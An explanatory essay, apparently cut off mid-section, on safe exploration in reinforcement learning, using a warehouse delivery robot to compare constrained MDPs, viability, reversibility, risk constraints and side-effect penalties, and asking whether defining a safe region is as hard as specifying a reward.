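# Defining a safe exploration space for AI systems, and whether it is as hard as specifying the right rewards

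## Exploration, rewards and limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act and strengthening the behaviour that earns reward. The system isn't shown the right actions, so it has to find them by trial and error, and some of what it tries will turn out badly. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to let the system learn like this without causing unacceptable harm. A common approach is to define a safe region, or safe exploration space, which is a set of states, actions or policies within which the system may experiment freely. Someone has to set the boundary of that region. Researchers disagree about how much that person must know about what people want, and in particular whether they must know as much as they would need to specify a correct reward.

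### A robot that learns delivery routes

Suppose a company buys a wheeled robot to carry parcels across a warehouse from a packing station to a loading bay, and wants the robot to learn its own routes. In reinforcement learning, the robot is the agent, and the warehouse, including its shelves and staff, is the environment. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position, whether it holds a parcel, how much charge it has left and where the nearest people are. An action is a move the robot can make, such as rolling a metre forward or setting the parcel down. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a lookup table in a tiny problem, but in most modern systems it is a neural network that gives a probability for each action.

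After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The company's engineers write the reward function that produces these numbers, and a first attempt might be 1 point for a parcel delivered and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from start to finish, here from the packing station until the parcel reaches the bay or time runs out. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counted at a discount:

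$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes quick routes score better than slow ones. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. So if the robot knows a 17-step route along the outer wall and there is also a 15-step route through a narrow middle aisle, the aisle route is slightly better. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in the warehouse.

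The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The robot does not know them at the start. If it did, and the warehouse were simple enough, it could compute the best route without experimenting.

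### Random exploration and learned exploration

Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to. Suppose the robot starts with an estimated return of zero for every route and happens to reach the bay by the outer wall on an early run. Its estimate for that route rises to about 0.84, while the others stay at zero. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will follow the outer wall forever and never discover the middle aisle. The reward for one action gives no information about the actions the robot did not take, so without outside help it has to try them.

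The simplest remedy is a rule called epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all its actions, including the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot reaches a junction where it can stay on the outer route, which has the higher estimate, or turn into the middle aisle. It stays on its route 95% of the time and turns off 5% of the time. Murphy's table of this two-action case shows that the 5% does not depend on how bad the other option looks. The robot tries the weaker action one time in twenty whether the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. Under this rule, a robot moving along the edge of the loading bay, beside a one-metre drop, would steer towards the drop as often as it would test a slightly slower aisle.

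Boltzmann exploration is gentler because the lower an action's estimate, the less often the robot takes it. In the same table, it practically never takes the action estimated at 1 against 9, but takes the one estimated at 4.9 against 5.1 about 45% of the time. This protects the robot only if its estimate for the dangerous action is already low, which requires that it has gone over the edge before or that somebody has told it about edges. Engineers can also add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for actions the robot has seldom tried in a given state. The bonus can speed up learning, but it also draws the robot towards places that nobody has checked.

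With all of these rules, an engineer writes the exploration into the training program, but a policy can also learn to explore. Suppose pallets block the middle aisle on some days. A policy with a memory might learn to take a one-step detour to look down the aisle before entering it, because doing so increased its total reward over many training runs. Murphy notes that policies with memory typically do not plan such information-gathering moves, but that the behaviour can arise through meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks to get better at learning new ones.

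Language models can also learn to explore. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model on text versions of puzzles such as Sokoban and MineSweeper and on a simulated web shop. They gave the model up to three attempts at each task, had it write a reflection after each failure, and credited early attempts with part of the reward from later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The model learned to use its early attempts to gather information. Its success rate was higher than that of standard RL by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 in the web shop. At test time, it adapted from one attempt to the next without changing its weights.

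In across-episode exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, the training algorithm sends the robot down different routes on different runs to find out where the reward is, often reducing the reward on the current run. In within-episode exploration, such as the look down the aisle, the policy gathers information that it can use before the run ends. The training that Jiang and colleagues used makes this distinction less clear, since it rewards the policy itself for exploration that increases reward in a later episode.

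This distinction matters for safety. To keep an epsilon-greedy robot away from the edge, an engineer can edit the rule, for instance by removing certain actions from the list it draws from. Learned exploration is encoded in a network's weights, which contain no such list, and it continues after training ends. It may also carry over assumptions from training. In the puzzle experiments, a wasted first attempt only delayed the model because each new attempt began from the same starting position, but a warehouse does not reset after a failed attempt.

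### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of exploration assumes reversibility, which some of the literature calls ergodicity. This means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. An algorithm that simply favours rarely visited states does well under this assumption, because the agent can always come back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) drew attention to the assumption and pointed out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. For example, a robot that has rolled off a loading bay cannot drive back up, and a worker whose foot it crushed is still injured after the episode ends.

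The robot will learn to keep away from the edge if the reward function includes a penalty of −100 for going over, but it discovers the penalty only by going over. If its policy is a neural network, it may take many falls to change its behaviour reliably.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. The warehouse robot, for example, might never leave the packing station. Designers have no way to calculate the right penalty from the level of safety they want and check it before training starts. Even a penalty that produces a careful policy by the end of training does not ensure that the agent is careful throughout training.

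None of this matters much in a simulator, because simulated falls hurt nobody, and most of RL's successes up to 2019 came from simulators. Ray and colleagues expected RL to rely less on simulators for problems that involve people or very complex systems, which are hard to simulate faithfully. A simulated warehouse can teach the robot about shelves and ramps, but it is less likely to capture how a tired picker reacts when a robot comes round the corner.

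### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely cited paper, treats safe exploration and writing rewards as separate problems. It lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning and groups them by where the design goes wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or the right objective may be impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration belongs to another group, in which the objective may be entirely correct but the system still causes harm because it has not learned enough yet. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A correct reward function would score that action very low, but a robot that has not yet learned this might still try it.

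Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration rules, such as epsilon-greedy, make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They also warned that more sophisticated methods could do greater harm, because coherently following a bad plan may be worse than moving at random. In the warehouse example, a robot that moves at random near the edge of the bay will often correct itself on the next step, whereas one that commits to exploring toward the edge for twenty steps will go over.

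Engineers often deal with this by hard-coding protections. A learning helicopter can carry a fixed routine that overrides the policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The warehouse robot could have a sensor that cuts the motors when a person comes within a metre. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Three years later, Achiam, Ray and Amodei made the same distinction when they announced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for measuring progress on safe exploration. Their example was a factory arm that flails at random early in its training. A barrier around the arm protects the workers, but they noted that such a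 simple fix will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

Among the alternatives in the 2016 paper, bounded exploration is the closest to defining a safe region. If the designers know that part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action inside it is recoverable or does limited harm, they can let the agent explore freely there. For example, a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, can try any action while flying far above the ground, because a human or another control program has ample time to rescue it. Designers who also have a model that predicts the results of actions can check, before each action, whether it would take the drone out of the safe region.

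The designers of that region mostly need to know how fast the drone falls and how long a rescue takes, which are questions of physics. The only human preference they need to consider is that the drone not crash, which nobody disputes. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be an empty, fenced-off hall with a flat floor, where it could learn a good deal about steering and braking but very little about delivering parcels among people. If the region must include the aisles where staff work, the designers need a much longer account of what counts as harm.

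### Limits as a separate part of the problem

A fence limits where the robot can be. The standard way of writing limits in RL is more general, and it goes by the name of constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions added, each separate from the reward function. A cost function is a numerical score that marks unwanted events, and the designer sets a threshold for it, the amount of cost that is permissible. For the robot, one cost function might score 1 whenever it touches a shelf, and another might score 1 whenever it comes within half a metre of a person. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected return among those that keep each expected total cost at or below its threshold:

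$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here π is a policy, J_r(π) is its expected return, J_{c_i}(π) is its expected total of the i-th cost, d_i is the threshold for that cost, and k is the number of cost functions. The policies that satisfy all k conditions form the feasible set, which is a safe region of policies rather than places. If the threshold for shelf contacts is 0.02 per run, a policy that averages one contact in fifty runs is acceptable, but one that averages two is unacceptable no matter how many extra parcels it delivers.

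OpenAI explains the difference between a constraint and a penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. In constrained RL, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

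Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration, and papers on safe RL still tend to start from the CMDP, including *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026). The constraints limit expected totals, so the guarantee is only statistical, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) stresses. A robot well within its threshold can still run into someone. Rival definitions of safety differ on whether an average is the right thing to limit at all. The CMDP also defines which policies are acceptable without providing a way to keep to those policies while learning. The robot may have to touch some shelves before it can estimate how often a policy touches them.

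The engineers who write a robot's cost functions can only include the hazards they think of. They will easily think of shelves and people, but suppose they forget about the fire exit, and the robot learns that the quickest place to wait for its next parcel is right in front of it. Blocking the exit adds nothing to any of their costs, and a reward function written by the same engineers with the same oversight would not have penalized it either. Ray and colleagues report this as a standing criticism of constrained RL: errors in the constraints can make an agent unsafe just as errors in the reward can, so constraints only move the problem of matching a system to its users' intentions from one place to another. They conjecture in reply that constraints are easier to learn and to carry from task to task than rewards are. If the critics are right, the 2016 separation between the correct objective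 and safe exploration does not hold, because saying where an agent may safely experiment requires already knowing much of what a correct reward would contain.

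## Deciding what counts as safe

The engineers who forgot the fire exit had in effect defined a run as safe if the robot touched no shelves and kept away from people. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and mentions several more that do not fit its scheme. Every definition combines facts about how the environment behaves, such as a robot's braking distance, with judgements about what would be bad, such as how serious a near miss is. Engineers can measure only the facts, and the proportion of fact to judgement varies a great deal between definitions.

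### Labels on states

In the simplest definition, a person labels each state safe or unsafe, and the agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues give a softer version that limits the expected number of visits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t\in U)\le \xi$$

Here U is the set of unsafe states, and Pr_π(s_t ∈ U) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in one of them at step t. H is the episode length, γ is the discount factor and ξ is the threshold. The designer only has to recognise unsafe states, and does not need to know how the agent might reach them.

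That is also the weakness of the definition. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 15 m away, with no room to steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Anyone looking at it at that moment would see an undamaged vehicle on open floor. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25\ \text{m}$$

A vehicle that needs 25 m to stop but is 15 m from a wall will hit it at about 12.6 m/s, even if it brakes at once. If only the crash itself is labelled unsafe, the vehicle counts as safe until the impact. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that avoiding failure states at each step is not enough, because an agent can reach a state that is not itself a failure but from which it can no longer avoid failing.

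The designer could correct the labels by marking as unsafe every combination of speed and distance where the distance is less than v²/16. At 15 m from the wall, the highest safe speed is then about 15.5 m/s. Nobody can see this label by looking at the vehicle, because it depends on a calculation about the brakes and the floor, and it changes when they do. If a wet floor halved the braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle would need 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the labels would have to change even though the designer's opinion of crashes stayed the same.

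### States from which harm is unavoidable

Researchers call the corrected set the viability kernel. It contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever:

$$S_V = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ started at } s \text{ keeps } s_t \notin S_F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

S_F is the failure set, the set of states the designer wants the agent never to enter. For the vehicle, the kernel is every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/16.

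*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of a spaceship hovering where gravity gets stronger closer to the ground. It has five states, and state 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but its thrusters are too weak to save it. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, meaning the ship can still avoid crashing, although in state 3 only one action does so, and the ship can never climb back to states 1 or 2. Heim and colleagues measure the agent's remaining room for error by counting the actions that keep it viable.

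*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how a computer can find the kernel if the dynamics are known. It starts with every state-action pair that does not fail immediately. It then deletes the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, and repeats this until there are no more pairs to delete. For the vehicle, the deletions spread backwards from the wall and reach a distance of 25 m at a speed of 20 m/s.

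Random disturbances make safety harder to define. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the agent can avoid failure with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) allows for random disturbances of any size. Safety can't be guaranteed forever under such disturbances, so the paper requires only a probability of at least 1 − δ over a fixed number of steps. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It assumes an adversary that sees each action and then picks the worst disturbance available, and it counts a state as viable only if some policy avoids failure whatever the adversary does.

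This definition offers fairly good support for the view that a safe region is easier to specify than a reward. The method of Eisele and colleagues needs only a failure set and some initial data, and it learns the dynamics itself. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and walking, it cut failures during training at least 100-fold compared with established methods. Failure is easy to define in those tasks, though. Heim and colleagues say that engineers often write safety functions by hand, based on indicators such as engine temperature or ground slope. They warn that these functions have the same problems as handwritten rewards, since they only approximate the danger, take a lot of work and carry the designer's biases.

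A viable state can still be useless. A warehouse robot stuck behind a rack can stay there indefinitely without failing, unless someone listed getting stuck as a failure.

### Being able to return

Reversibility rules out the wedged robot without anyone having to list it. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out of it, and to a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the power is cut. Full reversibility is too much to require, because there is nearly always some tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system. They therefore set a minimum probability of being able to return. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if

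$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{ such that } \ \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\right] \ge \delta$$

The agent leaves its home state and explores until it is recalled at a random time, when it switches to a return policy. To count as safe, it must have at least probability δ of getting home. This probability is calculated from the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of dynamics for the environment. The designer supplies the home state, the initial belief and the safety level δ, but no list of harms.

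The definition applies to policies because labeling individual states or actions as safe or unsafe cannot express it. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies share a state and a first action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in how often the agent repeats a risky action. If a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a ramp, one crossing may be acceptable, but a hundred crossings give it a 63% chance of getting stuck. Whether the ramp is safe therefore depends on how often the robot's policy has it cross.

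The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two doors leads home, but not which, and the wrong door locks behind the robot. A way home exists in every possible version of the warehouse, yet the robot has only an even chance of finding it. The formula therefore requires a single return policy across the whole belief.

### Why the exact rule is too hard to compute

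Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause has at least one true entry.

The proof turns the puzzle into a journey. The way home has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three doors, one for each entry in the clause. A door lets the agent through only if its entry is true. The agent doesn't know the values of the variables and treats every assignment as equally likely. Once it has left home and reached the far end, it has some chance of getting back if and only if at least one assignment opens a door at every stage, which means the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always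 tell whether a safe policy exists could therefore tell whether any given 3SAT puzzle has a solution, and no known method does that in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

The designer of the journey knows exactly what they want, which is for the agent to come home, so this difficulty has nothing to do with human values. The result concerns the general case, so the problem may be easy in a particular warehouse.

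Moldovan and Abbeel's solution is to search a smaller set of policies. They replace all the possible environments with their average, and subtract a penalty for each action whose result is uncertain:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}])\big]$$

The penalty is zero when the agent knows what the action does. With the penalty included, the estimated chance of return is never higher than the true one, so every policy that passes the test is δ-safe, though some δ-safe policies fail it. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way home from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the exploration policy that yields the most information while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. After taking one action, the agent updates its belief and repeats both steps.

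### The grid and the Mars terrain

They first tested the method on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can step down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it reaches a square. In one grid, moving east brings a large exploration bonus, but the way back depends on the height of a square the agent hasn't seen. The five heights are equally likely and one of them would block the return, so the move is safe with probability 0.8.

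Suppose getting home depends on a single step that works with probability 0.8. In the average environment, a failed step leaves the agent where it was, free to try again, so its chance v of getting home satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1. The true chance is only 0.8, because a cliff that is too high on the first attempt is still too high on the tenth. For a step that either works or does not, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Including it gives v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, so v = 0.6. The method therefore puts the risk of not getting home at 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. This matches the experiment, in which the agent refuses the move when δ is 1 and makes it only when δ is 0.6 or lower. With δ set at 0.75, the agent would refuse the move even though its true chance of getting home, 0.8, meets the standard.

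The second test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, in units of entropy.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Average planning time per step |
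|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety rule | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average terrain and no penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level δ of 0.98. No policy was safe at δ = 1. Caution can therefore help learning, but too much limits it. Some caution more than doubled what the rover learned, and relaxing δ from 0.98 to 0.70 then increased it almost fivefold.

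### Good acts that cannot be undone, and harm that can

Ray and colleagues, citing earlier work by Pecka and Svoboda, object that requiring actions to be reversible rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. The warehouse robot, for example, could never put a parcel on a lorry that is about to leave. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant in many other cases.

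The test also lets some harm through. A robot passes if it blocks the fire exit for an hour and then drives home. Whether it passes after knocking a worker over and driving home depends on what the state includes. If the state covers only the robot's position and charge, the robot has returned to where it started. If it also covers the worker's health, the robot may have no way back to the home state. Adding more detail does not solve the problem, because a state that includes every scratch on the floor never occurs twice, and then no policy is reversible. Somebody has to decide which changes matter enough to include, so choosing the state variables is a judgement about values.

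The objection about good irreversible acts has a reasonable answer, which is that the rule applies to exploration, when the agent does not yet know whether an irreversible action is good. Engineers can allow the robot to load lorries once they have checked how it does so. Reversible harm is harder to deal with. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can take extra constraints, including a deadline for getting home and a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires the agent to avoid both unsafe actions and getting stuck. These additions work, but they require engineers to specify what counts as harm, which reversibility seemed to make unnecessary. Reversibility can also be too strict if the aim is just to avoid failure, since the spaceship in state 3 will never crash but cannot go back.

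### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

The constrained MDP limits expected cost, J_c(π) ≤ d, so the designer must choose a cost function and a threshold d. Suppose a near miss with a person costs 1 and the threshold is 0.02 per run. One robot has one near miss every fifty runs. Another has none in 999 runs and then twenty in the next, when it drives into the crowd at a shift change. Both average 0.02 per run, so they count as equally safe under this definition.

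A chance constraint separates them. It limits the probability that the total cost of a run reaches some level C:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big) \le d$$

With C at 5, the first robot never has a bad run, while the second has one in a thousand. The designer must now choose both C and d, and the constraint doesn't measure how far a bad run exceeds C, so twenty near misses count the same as two hundred. Conditional value at risk, which Ray and colleagues also list, corrects this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 0.1%, the average is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second.

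Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, so some methods limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. Wachi and colleagues prove that this is a cautious substitute, because the probability of at least one visit is never greater than the expected number of visits. The expected number can be much larger. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in 1% of runs and stays for ten steps each time averages 0.1 visits per run, because each step counts as a visit. It would fail a limit of 0.05 on the expected number but meet the same limit on the probability, which is 0.01.

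The extreme option is to judge a policy by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example by Heger with two policies whose expected returns are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns 310 + 2γ. The worst-case rule picks the second, and few people would disagree. But the rule also gives weight to disasters that are almost impossible. Gaskett tested a worst-case algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. In a warehouse, someone could step in front of the robot on any route, so under this rule the best policy may be never to leave the packing station. Heger also proposed a milder rule that ignores outcomes below a chosen probability, but the designer then has to choose a threshold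 again.

Heger's rule also uses the worst *return*, so it depends on the reward function. If the engineers left the fire exit out of the reward, a blocked exit will not affect the worst-case return either.

### A limit at every step

Some rules have nothing to do with totals or averages. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. They require every cost to stay within its limit at every step:

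$$C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w_i \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every cost } i$$

A limit on the total can take this form too, if it has to hold in every run. Wachi and colleagues do this by tracking how much of the limit remains. If the robot may touch shelves three times in a shift and has already touched them twice, the limit for its next step is one contact. They note that constraints which must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages.

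A limit at every step can fail to keep the vehicle safe. If the cost is 1 for touching the wall and 0 otherwise, the vehicle is within the limit at 15 m, but no action can keep it there for much longer. The rule works only if the cost function also marks the states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the designer still needs the braking calculation. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that keep such limits from the start of training by confining the agent to a predefined set of safe policies need a great deal of prior knowledge about the environment.

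### Low variance of return

Another proposal treats unpredictability as the danger and limits the variance of the return, Var(R) ≤ α. Wachi and colleagues consider it useful in finance, where investors weigh average profit against its spread. It works less well as a definition of safety, because a robot that clips the same shelf in the same way on every run can have zero variance. Unexpectedly good returns also raise the variance, so a robot that discovers a shortcut has a higher variance than before. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare but severe events, and that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard in general.

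Ray and colleagues argue that any measure based only on the return wrongly mixes task performance with safety. Defining safety this way also means that specifying the safe region cannot be easier than specifying the reward, because the designer has to write the reward first.

### Small side effects

The most ambitious proposal is a boundary that would work for almost any task without a list of harms. Amodei and colleagues use the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the room contains many other things the robot could break, so it might be better to penalise change in general. Side effects are probably more alike than the tasks that cause them. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. People have also arranged much of their surroundings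 to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

The obvious measure, the distance d(s_t, s₀) between the present state and the starting state, gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, including change that people make. In the warehouse, it might put parcels back after staff had moved them.

A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing can be drastic in the middle of a task, such as when the robot is holding up a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing against a policy already known to be safe, but someone must first establish that it is safe. Any such measure also depends on how the designer describes the state. For example, a spinning fan can count as unchanging or as constantly changing, depending on which variables the designer chooses.

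"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. One candidate measure of influence is empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about its future state. Empowerment measures precision of control better than it measures harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment can even give the robot a reason to smash a vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

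These measures need little knowledge of particular harms, but they probably need a lot of knowledge about what people value. Amodei and colleagues point out that the real aim is to avoid harming others, and that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. A distance measure that gives a scratched floor the same weight as a broken arm is useless, and choosing better weights means deciding how much each change matters to people.

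### What each definition leaves to the designer

Even with perfect knowledge of the environment, the designer would still have to make the following decisions.

| Definition | Value judgements that remain |
|---|---|
| No visits to unsafe states | Which states are harmful |
| Failure remains avoidable | What counts as failure, and what risk of it is acceptable |
| Return remains possible | Which state is home, which changes matter, and how likely return must be |
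| Expected cost below a threshold | How bad each event is compared with the others, and how much is acceptable on average |
| Limits on probability or on the worst outcomes | How much harm makes a run bad, and how rare such runs must be |
| A limit at every step | What is unacceptable even once |
| Low variance of return | The whole reward function, and how much unpredictability is acceptable |
| Small side effects | What counts as a change, what to compare it with, and how much each change matters |

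Viability and reversibility spare the designer from judging one by one which harmless-looking states are dangerous, but identifying the dangerous ones requires knowledge of how the environment works. Both also depend on someone including the relevant harm in the failure set or the state description. If nobody does, the agent gets no warning. The designer must also choose the safety thresholds. Engineers could use data on slopes and wheels to work out what the Mars rover would learn at each safety level, but not to decide whether that knowledge was worth accepting up to a 30% chance of losing the rover.

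## Writing limits instead of rewards

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable when setting any limit, such as the Mars rover's safety level. This is one reason critics doubt that designers gain much by writing limits instead of rewards. They may mean that a limit and a reward have the same mathematical form, that writing them takes the same knowledge of what people want, or that they take the same amount of work to get right. One of these claims can be true without the others, since a limit might take far less work than a reward and still depend on the same knowledge.

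### How far costs resemble rewards

In a constrained MDP, expected cost has the same definition as expected return, with a cost function in place of the reward function. Engineers can therefore make the same mistakes in either, such as measuring the distance to the nearest person with a sensor that can't detect people behind stacked pallets. Ray and colleagues infer from this similarity that cost functions can describe a vast range of limits, since the reward hypothesis holds that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals and purposes. But if cost functions can express as much as reward functions, they can also contain as many errors, which supports the critics.

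Limits differ in form from penalties because they have a threshold. A policy whose harm exceeds the threshold is ruled out however much reward it earns, and harm below the threshold doesn't count at all. Under a penalty, enough extra reward can always offset more harm.

The objection that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing rewards to writing constraints comes from research on alignment, which tries to get AI systems to act as their users intend. Many alignment researchers distrust handwritten specifications because the writers may forget to penalise an unsafe act or accidentally encourage a harmful one. With a constrained MDP, designers must specify costs and thresholds as well as a reward.

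Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, and that constraints may make this learning easier. They give three reasons:

- Separating what the agent should do from what it must not do tells the learning algorithm something about the structure of the problem. It can then search a smaller set of possibilities, which usually takes less data.
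- Prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.
- Safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold belongs at that point, and ordinary rewards have no equivalent.

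Ray and colleagues offer the claims about learning and transfer as conjectures, and exceptions are easy to find. A robot that lifts patients out of bed has to press on people's bodies, so it can't use the same contact limit as a robot that carries parcels. Some costs also have no saturation point. Every jerky movement wears out a robot arm a little, and less wear is always better.

### Whether constraints belong to the objective

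Some alignment researchers count the constraints as part of the training objective, just written in a slightly different way. They see constrained RL as mostly a kind of reward design, and think it helps with safe exploration only to the extent that it limits the training algorithm's exploration across episodes.

The same researchers object to defining safe exploration as avoiding accidental mistakes, because it is unclear who is making the mistake. If an accident is an outcome the trained system did not intend, then preventing accidents just means making the system more competent. If an accident is any outcome that the training objective scores badly, then every failure to generalise to a new situation is an accident. They would rather define safe exploration as making across-episode exploration less damaging.

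Others reply that machine-learning researchers already use the term "safe exploration" for avoiding accidental mistakes, and that the engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake. Engineers who train a self-driving car want no collisions at any stage, and they can use what they know about collisions to guide the training. On this account, benchmarks such as Safety Gym combine two ideas. One is to write the objective as a reward plus constraints, because it is hard to put the right trade-off into a single reward. The other is to count violations throughout training, not only at the end.

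The disagreement is mostly about words, and on either view writing the constraints is part of specifying the objective. An engineer who counts violations during training can count only what the cost function marks as a violation, so if the function omits blocked fire exits, the count will too.

### Three routes and the price of an accident

Engineers need different knowledge to set a penalty than to set a limit. Suppose the warehouse robot can take three routes to the loading bay, and the engineers subtract a penalty of w points for each accident.

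| Route | Reward | Accident risk per run | Score if w = 20 | Score if w = 50 | Score if w = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle aisle | 10 | 5% | **9.0** | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Side aisle | 9 | 1% | 8.8 | **8.5** | 7.8 |
| Outer wall | 8 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 | **8.0** |

The scores are 10 − 0.05w, 9 − 0.01w and 8. The middle aisle scores highest if w is below 25, the side aisle if w is between 25 and 100, and the outer wall if w is above 100. Engineers who want the robot to use the side aisle therefore don't need to know the exact penalty for an accident and can be wrong by a factor of up to four.

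Now suppose that they set a limit of 2% on the accident risk instead. The side aisle alone uses only half of the permitted risk, so the robot can earn more by taking the middle aisle on 25% of runs and the side aisle on the other 75%:

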